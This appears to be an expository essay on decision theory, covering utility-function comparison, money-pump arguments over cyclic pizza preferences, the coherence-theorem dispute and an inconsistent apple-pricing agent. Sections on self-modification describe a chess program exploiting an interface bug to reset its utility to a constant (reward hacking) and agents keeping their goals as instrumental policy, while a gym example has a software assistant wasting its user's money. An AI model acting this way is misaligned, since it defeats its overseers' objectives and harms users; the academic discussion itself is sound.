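# Comparing Utility Functions When One's Own Preferences Are Inconsistent or Path-Dependent

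## What it means to compare utility functions

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit together with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The theory's central tool is the utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. In textbook problems, the utility function is usually given, and the task is to work out what the agent should do. But sometimes an agent can choose the function itself. Someone considering a religious conversion or a new career is partly choosing what she will want afterwards, and a program with access to its own code could rewrite its goals outright.

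Here, comparing utility functions means judging which would be better to have. An agent with consistent preferences can judge by the preferences it holds now, but this is harder for an agent with inconsistent or shifting preferences because it has no stable, consistent set to judge by.

### Preferences, lotteries and four axioms

A preference relation is the list of an agent's judgements of the form "A over B" or "A and B equally good". The options can be plain outcomes, such as a mushroom pizza, or lotteries. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as a 30% chance of a mushroom pizza and a 70% chance of no pizza. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences over lotteries. It assumes four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states in modern form.

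*Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two options. Offered mushroom or pepperoni pizza, it either prefers one or considers them equally good. *Transitivity* means that if the agent likes mushroom at least as much as pepperoni, and pepperoni at least as much as anchovy, it also likes mushroom at least as much as anchovy.

*Continuity* applies to any three options ranked by preference, such as $100, $10 and nothing. It requires some probability at which the agent is indifferent between $10 for sure and a gamble that pays $100 with that probability and nothing otherwise. Many people reject this axiom when the worst outcome is death, because they think no chance of dying is small enough to accept for $10. Yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

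Under *Independence*, the choice between two lotteries doesn't depend on what they have in common. If the agent prefers mushroom to pepperoni, it also prefers "mushroom on heads, nothing on tails" to "pepperoni on heads, nothing on tails". The economist Maurice Allais found lotteries for which many people violate Independence. They take a sure $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when the shared 66% chance of $2,400 is replaced with a 66% chance of nothing, many prefer the remaining 33% chance of $2,500 to the remaining 34% chance of $2,400.

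Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents its preferences, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. An agent whose preferences can be represented this way is called coherent.

### Why the zero and the unit are free

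The numbers in a utility function come from the agent's preferences over lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and considers Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, Bangkok must get 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The new numbers are four times the old ones plus one, and they describe the same preferences.

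If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. A utility function's scale, meaning its zero and its unit, is therefore as arbitrary as the Celsius or Fahrenheit scale. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities carry information. Arbital's *Utility function* describes an agent with utility 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. The step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla, and it stays 60% if every number is doubled. But there is no fact about how much utility the agent has collected over its life.

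For the same reason, one agent's numbers cannot be compared directly with another's. Two travellers could agree on every choice between the three cities, lotteries included, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities but Cardiff least. We could not detect this difference from their preferences alone.

### The consistent agent's ranking

Suppose an agent will soon choose among three outcomes, A, B and C. Its utility function, u = (10, 6, 0), assigns 10 to A, 6 to B and 0 to C. Before choosing, it can replace u with v = (0, 8, 9) or w = (5, 9, 0). To evaluate a candidate, the agent predicts which outcome it would choose with that function, then scores that outcome using u.

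| Function the agent ends up with | What it then chooses | Worth by u | Worth by v |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = (10, 6, 0) | A | 10 | 0 |
| w = (5, 9, 0) | B | 6 | 8 |
| v = (0, 8, 9) | C | 0 | 9 |

By u, adopting v is a disaster because the agent would then choose C, the worst outcome under u. Keeping u is just as bad by v, since the agent would choose A, the worst outcome under v. The function w is a tolerable second best by both u and v. The comparison works in essentially the same way under uncertainty. If C has an even chance of being unavailable, an agent with v would get C half the time and B the other half, so by u the switch to v is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, still well below the 10 from keeping u.

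So the agent can rank every candidate, but the ranking favors the utility function it started with. An agent that started with v would fill in the same table and reach the opposite conclusion.

Picking the function that yields the bigger number does not solve this problem, because each function's unit is arbitrary. The agent gets A and scores 10 with u, and gets C and scores 9 with v, so u seems better. Doubling v to (0, 16, 18) changes no preference, and the agent would still choose C, but it would now score 18 and v would seem better. Comparing the two numbers requires putting both functions on a common scale, which the preferences themselves do not supply.

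### When an agent leaves its utility function alone

Preferring whichever utility function gives the bigger number would be a mistake even if all the functions shared a scale. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that at each step chooses both an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. All the utility functions take values between 0 and 1. The agent adds up utility over time, multiplying it by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, for each step of delay. The model allows for three ways of valuing the future, which lead to very different behaviour.

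A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. This is the bigger-number rule with a fixed scale. The agent's best plan is to adopt a function that assigns 1 to everything, which gives the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Instead of a move, it submits a command that resets its utility function to "return 1", which gives it a perfect score from then on, whatever happens on the board.

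An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but assumes that modifying itself won't affect its later choices. In the table above, it would expect to choose A even after adopting v. It therefore rates changing its function and keeping it equally, and may adopt a disastrous one by accident.

A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its current utility function, and it predicts that the function it adopts will govern its later actions. This is the reasoning behind the table. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy (a rule that picks an action for every possible history), it still acts optimally by its original function at every later point it reaches. The chess program, if built this way, would predict that it would win fewer games with a constant utility of 1, so it would leave its function unchanged.

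The theorem is somewhat weaker than the paper's own summary, that the agent "will not self-modify". The agent may modify itself, as long as the change doesn't make its actual behaviour worse by the original function. For example, it could swap u for (1, 0, 0), since it would still choose A. One could also object that the result is close to a tautology, since an agent that maximises u with perfect foresight does well by u. Everitt and colleagues admit as much about the agent's good performance. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that a harmless optimal policy exists, and they prove that all optimal policies are harmless in this way.

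None of this depends much on what the agent wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change its desires in a way that will lead it to choose a. Gallow draws the agent's present desires at random and allows it to care about the change for its own sake. Keeping its desires is still more likely to be the better option, because the agent then gets the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it only one. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the odds are two to one in favor of keeping.

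*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, raises a philosophical objection to this whole line of thought. *Instrumental rationality* means taking suitable means to one's ends. The paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal. This may be right about instrumental rationality in general, but it has less force against an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent still has u when it decides whether to adopt v, and adopting v is an act like any other, worth 0 under u where the alternative is worth 10. The objection also leaves the ranking intact, since it concerns only whether the agent would be irrational to ignore the ranking.

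### When changing the function pays

The theorem depends on the assumption, made in the model of Everitt and colleagues, that what the agent observes can depend on its ordinary actions but never on the changes it makes to itself. This assumption often fails when there are other agents around, because they may be able to tell what the agent wants.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) work through such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. To do better by its utility function u, an agent may have to change u and not just its behaviour, because other people sometimes respond to the function rather than the behaviour. In the paper's starkest example, a villain with a neuroscanner that reads utility functions threatens to destroy everything the victim values unless the victim changes what it values.

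Using the same table, suppose a milder adversary, a neighbour who can read the agent's utility function, blocks A and B for anyone who still has u and doesn't interfere with anyone else. If the agent keeps u, it can only choose C, which is worth 0. If it adopts w, it will choose B, which is worth 6 by u. The agent should now adopt w, because doing so leads to a better outcome by u.

Less violent examples come from bargaining. Two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. If one visibly has a utility function that rates any share below $80 as terrible, the other will probably settle for $20. If both try this, they get nothing. Promises work similarly. An agent offers Alice a reward for cooperating, but once she has cooperated, it would gain by keeping the reward, and Alice can foresee this. If the agent openly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, Alice can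 believe the offer, and the agent does better by its original utility function.

Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. They think this will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its function. An agent described by Gallow is an exception. Its only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right one changes the goal back. No one else is involved, but the agent should press left and let its goal change, because otherwise it never gets to press left. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent could have pressed left and kept its goal, but Gallow's agent can't press left without changing its goal.

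In all of these cases, the agent's present function governs its choices until the agent replaces it. Later choices can then lead to outcomes that are terrible by the original function. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants only paperclips and allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks. To build trust, each adopts a function that gives equal weight to both products, and each expects more of its favourite product as a result. Then a third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless the other two adopt its preferences. By their new function, the extra thumbtacks make up for a universe without paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has approved both changes, and the result is the worst possible one by its original goal.

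The agent could have protected itself by building into the first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. But allies have more reason to distrust an agent whose old goals can still block later changes.

### Three ways to lose the standard

The consistent agent could do all this because it had a single utility function that covered every outcome and did not change during the comparison. Which of these properties is missing depends on the kind of problem an agent has with its preferences.

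Cyclic preferences remove the function. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates Transitivity, and no numbers can represent it, since u(A) would have to be larger than u(B), u(B) larger than u(C), and u(C) larger than u(A). The agent may still be able to predict that one candidate function would lead it to A, another to B and a third to C. But its ranking of the candidates then runs in the same circle, and whichever one it settles on, it prefers another. (It may also be open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with.)

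When an agent's preferences are incomplete, too many utility functions fit them. Suppose the agent prefers A to C but has no view on how B compares with either, which is different from being indifferent. A completion is a preference relation that fills such gaps and keeps every preference the agent already had. Here, one completion puts B at the top and another puts it at the bottom. Every completion ranks a candidate leading to A above one leading to C, but completions differ on how to rank a candidate leading to B, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

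Such gaps need not be a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require a preference between them. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists ask only that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking any other requirement of rationality.

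Path-dependent preferences are harder to spot because the agent may satisfy all four axioms at any given moment and so have a valid utility function. But which function it has depends on what it previously held, did or experienced. One history leads it to u, and another would have led it to v. The agent therefore has no constant standard for comparing the two. Each function is worse when judged by the other, as in the table, and the agent's history determines which one it uses to judge.

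A single utility function could cover path-dependent preferences if each outcome included its history, so that "A, having owned A before" and "A, having owned B before" counted as different outcomes. But if outcomes can be redescribed without restriction, any preferences can be made consistent, and requiring consistency no longer rules anything out.

An agent in one of these conditions may still have to decide which utility function to have, but it lacks the fixed standard that the consistent agent had in u. A replacement, if there is one, might come from the agent's own preferences, through consistency requirements or any judgements that survive the conflict. Or the agent might need an external standard, a measure of better and worse that does not come from its own preferences.

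## A preference circle among three pizza toppings

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues against cyclic preferences using an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, but the agent may not care about assigning numbers to pizzas. Yudkowsky therefore looks for a fault that the agent itself would recognise.

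Suppose the agent is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza. A trader offers to switch it to pineapple for a penny. The agent prefers pineapple to mushroom, so it pays. Before the slice arrives, the trader offers to switch pineapple to onion for free, then onion to mushroom for free, and the agent accepts both offers. The agent is now about to get mushroom again but has one penny less, and the trader can start over.

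Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. The agent could have kept both its slice and its penny. We can see the mistake without knowing whether mushroom is better than onion, because we only have to compare a mushroom slice with the same slice plus a penny.

An agent can have circular preferences even when each ranking behind them is consistent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, mentions agents that judge options by three criteria and prefer whichever option wins on at least two. Suppose our agent ranks the toppings, from best to worst, onion, pineapple, mushroom for taste; pineapple, mushroom, onion for price; and mushroom, onion, pineapple for health. It then prefers onion to pineapple because of taste and health, pineapple to mushroom because of taste and price, and mushroom to onion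 because of price and health.

### What the trader relies on

The trader needs an agent that acts on its preferences and will pay a little to do so. Yudkowsky admits that someone might prefer pineapple too weakly to spend a penny on it, and suggests imagining a stronger preference instead, such as not wanting one's house to burn down. Gustafsson generalizes this into the principle that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. Without this principle, an agent could escape every money pump by never paying for anything.

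The agent must also count the penny as a loss. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in losing money if one doesn't care about having more of it, but the trader could instead take something the agent does care about. Yudkowsky points out that even if no money changes hands, the agent spends time moving slices around when it could be getting other things it wants.

Finally, the agent must treat each offer as if it were the last. This is the weakest assumption in the argument, because losing to someone who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality. For the argument to be fair, the agent should know about all three offers from the start.

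An agent that knows this can use backward induction, which means predicting its last choice and working back from there. If it held onion, it would accept mushroom. Giving up pineapple for onion would therefore leave it with mushroom, which it likes less than pineapple, so it will refuse the onion. It therefore pays the penny, gets pineapple and stops, having bought a topping it prefers at a price it was willing to pay. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the argument.

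### A pump that works on an agent with foresight

Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) had already presented a pump that works against an agent who uses backward induction. The trader repeats offers that the agent refuses, making at most three in total. But the agent must predict what it would do after making an irrational choice, and it is unclear why it should trust itself to choose rationally from then on.

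Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by having the trader ask for the payment first. In the pizza example, the agent holds a mushroom slice and knows that the trader will make up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a penny to keep mushroom and end the trading | Mushroom, a penny poorer | The trader offers onion |
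| Swap mushroom for onion, free | Onion | The trader offers pineapple |
| Swap mushroom for pineapple, free | Pineapple | Mushroom, with the penny |

If the trader offered pineapple, the agent would accept, because it prefers pineapple to mushroom. Refusing onion would therefore leave it with pineapple, so it would accept onion, which it prefers to pineapple. Refusing to pay the penny would therefore leave it with onion, so it pays, because it prefers mushroom to onion even at the cost of a penny. The agent has paid a penny for the mushroom slice it already had, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

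Gustafsson's proof that the agent must pay assumes only that the agent trusts itself at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. Suppose it could reach the pineapple offer without choosing irrationally. It would accept pineapple, so refusing onion would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that it could reach the onion offer without choosing irrationally. It would accept onion, so refusing to pay would have been irrational, which is again a contradiction. Paying is therefore the only rational choice.

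If the circle persists when every topping comes with the same extra amount of money, Gustafsson can extend the money pump until the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it could have kept for free.

Some philosophers reply that the agent does nothing wrong when it pays. It can't make its future self refuse the onion and the pineapple, so keeping mushroom for free isn't an option. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent can't rely on its future self.

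The agent could also describe its options in more detail. Perhaps it prefers mushroom for a penny to onion, but not when it could have had the mushroom for free. To keep redescription from making every choice consistent, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it requires indifference here. This may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about what an agent is allowed to care about that we can't derive from consistency alone.

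Arif Ahmed proposes that agents regulate themselves by avoiding, where they can, any option that might lead to an outcome they would reject if they could choose from all the outcomes at once. An agent following this rule would refuse to pay for its own slice. Gustafsson replies that his proof applies to this agent too. He also constructs a money pump with lotteries in which both of the agent's initial options lead to outcomes it would reject, so it can't avoid them by following the rule.

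A *resolute* agent makes a plan and sticks to it. It could decide to refuse all three offers and then do so, even though, when the last offer came, it would prefer pineapple to mushroom. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit such an agent, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks we should judge locally whether an action is rational. Gustafsson likewise assumes that only the options still open should matter to a choice. One can reject this assumption, and I don't consider the matter settled, because Rabinowicz himself questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

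Even if resoluteness is a good defence, it doesn't determine which plan the agent should make. The agent could plan to end up with mushroom, onion or pineapple without losing any money, and its preferences among these three plans are as circular as its preferences among the toppings.

### Three repairs and three best toppings

Some critics object that an agent could revise its preferences when it notices the money pump. Gustafsson replies that if the agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, the argument has succeeded. But the agent then has to decide what to replace them with, since reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle and leaves a consistent order.

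| Preference reversed | New order, best first | Choice when all three are available |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom over onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom | Onion |
| Onion over pineapple | Pineapple, mushroom, onion | Pineapple |
| Pineapple over mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple | Mushroom |

Each of these orders stops the original pump at a different point. The agent that likes onion best pays a penny for pineapple, swaps it for onion and refuses any further trade. The agent that likes pineapple best pays the penny and refuses the onion. The agent that likes mushroom best never trades. No agent ends up with a slice it could have had for less.

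Yudkowsky says explicitly that the argument doesn't determine how the agent should sort out its preferences. He counts at least six consistent orders of the toppings, any of which would stop the agent from paying to go in circles. The three orders missing from the table each reverse two of the original preferences, so an agent that wants to change as little as possible can rule them out. That still leaves the three orders in the table, which each reverse one.

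No rule based only on the agent's preferences can choose among these three toppings. Suppose we relabel onion as pineapple, pineapple as mushroom, and mushroom as onion. "Onion over pineapple" becomes "pineapple over mushroom", "pineapple over mushroom" becomes "mushroom over onion", and "mushroom over onion" becomes "onion over pineapple". These are the same three preferences we started with, so the rule would have to give the same answer. But the relabelling changes every order with a single best topping. The only complete and transitive preference it leaves unchanged is indifference among all three. Replacing the circle with indifference treats the toppings equally, but it discards all three of the agent's original preferences.

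If the agent judges the repairs by its present preferences, the circle returns, and the trader could run the money pump again with utility functions instead of slices. An agent about to adopt the function that puts mushroom first would pay a penny to adopt the one that puts pineapple first. It would then switch for free to the onion function, and then back to the mushroom function.

The menu can sometimes help the agent decide which preference to reverse. Suppose the pizzeria never has pineapple and mushroom on the same day. Reversing the preference for pineapple over mushroom would then not change any of the agent's choices, so that repair would be better than the other two by its present preferences. But the original pump would also be impossible in this pizzeria, since it starts by offering pineapple to someone who is about to get mushroom. If the two toppings were available together only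 occasionally, the agent would have to weigh a rare disappointment against more frequent ones, so it would need to know how strong its preferences are as well as their direction.

Gustafsson discusses a choice rule for agents with cyclic preferences that excludes the same options. Under this rule, an agent may choose an option unless they prefer some available alternative both to that option and to everything they prefer that option to. The rule prevents waste by excluding mushroom for a penny when mushroom is available for free. Mushroom, onion and pineapple all pass, so the agent may choose any of them.

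It isn't obvious that the agent must give up the circle. In the comments on a post about coherence, one reader observed that the money pump depends on a conflict between the circle and the agent's dislike of paying for nothing, so an agent could keep the circle and drop the dislike. Another replied that such an agent would be unlikely to last long around others willing to exploit it. This is a practical reason to avoid cyclic preferences, and its strength depends on the agent's surroundings. Gustafsson instead argues that if an agent's preferences would force it to act irrationally in some possible situation, however unlikely, those preferences are irrational everywhere. He does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects, so an agent can't use his argument to judge how well its life would go with each repair.

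### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky presents the pizza story as one instance of a large family of "coherence theorems", so we might hope that the mathematics shows more than the story does. Three results come up most often.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in lotteries as given and proved that satisfying the four axioms is equivalent to having a utility function. Their theorem doesn't involve trades or losses, so we can't infer from it that the pizza agent, which violates Transitivity, will lose a penny.

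Leonard Savage's theorem doesn't require the probabilities to be given, so it applies to an agent betting on tomorrow's weather, for example, when there is no agreed chance of rain. If the agent's preferences among bets satisfy Savage's axioms, we can infer from them how likely it thinks rain is and how much it values each outcome, and it prefers whichever bet has the higher expected utility. This theorem also doesn't establish anything about whether an agent can be exploited.

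Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is about policies, which are rules for choosing an action given what one observes. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible states of the world.

Suppose a street vendor can stock ice cream, worth 4 to her in sun and 0 in rain; umbrellas, worth 0 in sun and 4 in rain; or newspapers, worth 1 either way. If the chance of sun is p, ice cream has an expected value of 4p and umbrellas 4(1 − p). At least one of these is 2 or more, so newspapers are never the best choice. They are also dominated, because tossing a fair coin between ice cream and umbrellas gives her an expected 2 in either weather. If newspapers were worth 3, they would be the best choice at p = ½, and no mixture of the other two would dominate them. According to the theorem, an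 option is best for some probabilities if and only if it is undominated.

Unlike the vendor, who began with a number for each outcome, the pizza agent has no such numbers. It can't get them from the complete class theorem, which constrains how an agent handles uncertainty but assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

None of the three results helps the agent choose a repair. Each of the three orders in the table above satisfies Transitivity, and the agent can extend any of them to lotteries so that the other axioms hold too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then guarantees a utility function for whichever order the agent picks.

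### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to how writers on AI safety use these results. They often claim that certain theorems show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, and they infer that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility. Thornley finds that none of the theorems they cite establishes the claim about dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes two of the properties it would need to establish. *Dutch book* arguments, which show that certain combinations of bets guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

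Thornley accepts that money-pump arguments for the axioms exist, but these rest on substantive assumptions that might be false, such as Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open matter. Yudkowsky is more careful on this point than some writers who cite his essay. In a footnote, he describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as theorems.

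Several people objected to Thornley's title in the comments. One proposed a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem clearly meets that definition. The commenter compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because some voting systems don't meet their assumptions. Thornley replied that people can use the name however they like, but on the looser definition the theorems no longer support the conclusion about advanced agents. I think Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, and the rest of the exchange is mostly about how to define "coherence theorem".

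Another commenter tried to supply the missing theorem, arguing that a penny pump would establish Transitivity, a trader who exploited gaps in the agent's preferences would establish Completeness, and the complete class theorem would finish the proof. Thornley replied that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down. He added that the pump rules out only circular preferences, and an agent can violate Transitivity without having circular preferences.

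Suppose the pizza agent still prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but becomes indifferent between onion and mushroom. Its preferences no longer form a circle, but they still aren't transitive. A third commenter showed how to pump such an agent. Starting with mushroom, it pays a penny for pineapple and another penny for onion. The trader then offers it a penny to go back to mushroom, and it accepts because it is indifferent between the two slices and wants the penny. It has lost a penny overall. Thornley conceded this case, but pointed out that the pump works only if the agent is indifferent, so it doesn't rule out an agent that has no view on how onion compares with mushroom.

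The dispute is mainly about incomplete preferences, and it doesn't much weaken the case against the original circle. Even if there were a theorem that every agent without a utility function follows dominated strategies, it wouldn't help the agent choose a repair. It would show only that the agent should have some utility function, and there are at least six to choose from.

### Whether any behaviour is inconsistent

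Thornley's discussion with the commenters raises a more basic problem, which is that we can't tell whether an agent is following a dominated strategy just by watching it trade. An agent might keep paying to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, Thornley says, it is following a dominated strategy, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

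Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes this point further in an argument that *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out before answering. For any agent, even one that only twitches on the ground, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, where a situation includes the entire history of the world so far. By this function, the agent always does the best it can. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump run by the airline, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

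The pizza agent could have a function like this too. It could assign 1 to the history in which it holds mushroom, pays for pineapple, takes onion and returns to mushroom, and 0 to every other history. The agent would then have paid for the sequence of trades it most prefers. If this defence were legitimate, consistency would not rule out the circle, let alone determine which repair to make.

Grace replies that Shah's argument shows only that any behaviour is possible for an agent that maximises expected utility. Some behaviour can still be much less likely than other behaviour. More importantly, whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

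She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. From outside, both cars are standing still. But the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off once they settle their disagreement.

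Grace's other example is closer to the pizza trades. A software assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Suppose the assistant's only goals are to get its user a gym membership, preferably a better one, and to leave the user with more money, but it weighs these goals inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards, even though we could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence.

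I think this is a good answer to Shah in the case of the pizza agent, which by stipulation has preferences about toppings and money but none about sequences of trades. But the answer requires that there are facts about an agent's preferences beyond its behavior, and Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what these facts are. She also leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

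If an agent does reform its preferences, Grace expects it to end up much like it was before, but with less conflict. For example, she thinks an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to develop a passion for riding dolphins. The pizza agent has no such middle value to settle on, because a ranking with onion first is as close to its old preferences as one with pineapple or mushroom first. Grace suspects that there may be no well-defined right way for an agent to correct its preferences, and that what it does will depend on its design.

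## An apple worth both one dollar and two

The pizza argument assumes that an agent with circular preferences has reason to mind losing a penny. Katja Grace questioned this in 2021. The agent approves of each trade that leads to the loss, so by its own judgements the loss is also equivalent to a series of improvements. Grace asked why the agent should change its preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

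Her own example uses prices instead of toppings and leads to a stronger conclusion, that an inconsistent agent may have no more reason to become more coherent than to become less coherent. She offered this as a puzzle and asked readers whether she had misunderstood the arguments for coherence.

### From two prices to every bundle

Grace's agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Other things equal, it prefers more apples to fewer and more money to less. These preferences are inconsistent only if both prices apply to the same apple in the same circumstances. As Grace notes elsewhere, an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days isn't inconsistent.

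We can write what the agent owns as a pair, (apples, dollars). Buying an apple for $1 changes the pair by (1, −1), and buying one for $2 changes it by (1, −2). Selling does the reverse. Suppose the agent buys m apples at $1 and n apples at $2, where a negative number means sales. Its holdings then change by (m + n, −m − 2n). To change them by exactly a apples and d dollars, it needs

m = 2a + d and n = −(a + d).

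These are whole numbers whenever a and d are, so the agent can get from any whole-number bundle to any other through swaps it is indifferent to.

| Result | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Gain $1 | Buy an apple for $1, sell it for $2 |
| Lose $1 | Buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1 |
| Gain an apple | Buy two for $1 each, sell one for $2 |
| Turn four apples into two | Sell four for $1 each, buy two for $2 each |

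This works because the determinant of the two swaps, 1 × (−2) − (−1) × 1, is −1. Two whole-number swaps reach every whole-number bundle exactly when their determinant is 1 or −1. With prices of $1 and $3, the determinant would be −2 and the agent could reach only half of those bundles. But if it could trade fractions of apples and dollars, any two different prices would let it reach every bundle.

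The inconsistency extends to any other good that has a price. Suppose the agent considers a loaf of bread worth $2. Since $2 is worth one apple at one price and two apples at the other, the loaf is worth both one apple and two. The agent could also get the loaf for nothing by repeating the apple trades twice to gain $2, then spending it on the loaf. Grace concludes that if everything else the agent wants has a consistent price, this one inconsistency makes the agent implicitly indifferent between all outcomes.

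Suppose the agent considers changing its preferences. It could settle on $1 as the price of an apple, which would save it $50 a year in bad trades, or it could adopt $5 as a third price and lose money faster. A consistent agent would rank these changes by their outcomes. But if this agent is indifferent between being $50 richer and being $50 poorer, it values the two changes equally. It could also use a different chain of swaps to value either change at any sum. So it can count either change as an improvement, even the one that makes it less coherent.

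### The preference the chain leaves out

Grace's chain relies on transitivity to get from "$1 is as good as an apple" and "an apple is as good as $2" to "$1 is as good as $2". But the agent would take the $2 if given a straight choice between $1 and $2. Its preferences already violate transitivity, so we can't use transitivity to work out what else it prefers.

We could keep the chain by removing the agent's preference for $2 over $1, along with its other preferences for having more. The agent would then be indifferent between all bundles, and a utility function that assigns every bundle the same number would represent its preferences. But that agent would be coherent and have nothing to reform. Grace's agent is inconsistent because it also wants more money, a preference her conclusion leaves out.

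If we keep this preference and still apply transitivity, $2 is better than itself, because $2 is better than $1, $1 is as good as an apple, and an apple is as good as $2. Similar chains make every bundle better than every other, rather than equal to it. This isn't a ranking, so it can't show that reform and further disorder are equally good.

Grace compares the agent's situation to believing a contradiction, which in classical logic implies everything. Suppose someone believes both that a shop is open and that it isn't. From the first belief, they can infer that either the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese. From the second, they can then infer that the moon is made of cheese. Almost everyone who discovers a contradiction in their beliefs concludes that one of the beliefs is wrong instead of reasoning this way, and some logicians have developed paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction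 doesn't imply everything. Grace herself observes that people with slightly inconsistent beliefs don't seem to think they believe everything, and that people with slightly incoherent preferences don't seem to think they're indifferent between everything.

She could reply that each swap reflects the agent's preferences just as much as its choice of $2 over $1 does, so it is arbitrary to trust the direct comparison over the chain. But the agent accepts every trade in the chain only because it changes the price it puts on an apple partway through, whereas the direct comparison doesn't depend on that price. Buying an apple for $2 and selling it for $1 loses a dollar whether apples are worth $1 or $2. If an apple is worth $2, the purchase is neutral and the sale is a loss, and if it is worth $1, the reverse is true.

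Some of the agent's judgements therefore hold at both prices. Three apples and $3 are better than one apple and $4 whether apples are worth $1 each ($6 against $5) or $2 each ($9 against $6). But three apples and $1 are worse than one apple and $4 when apples are worth $1 ($4 against $5), and better when they are worth $2 ($7 against $6), so the agent can't rank these two bundles without choosing a price.

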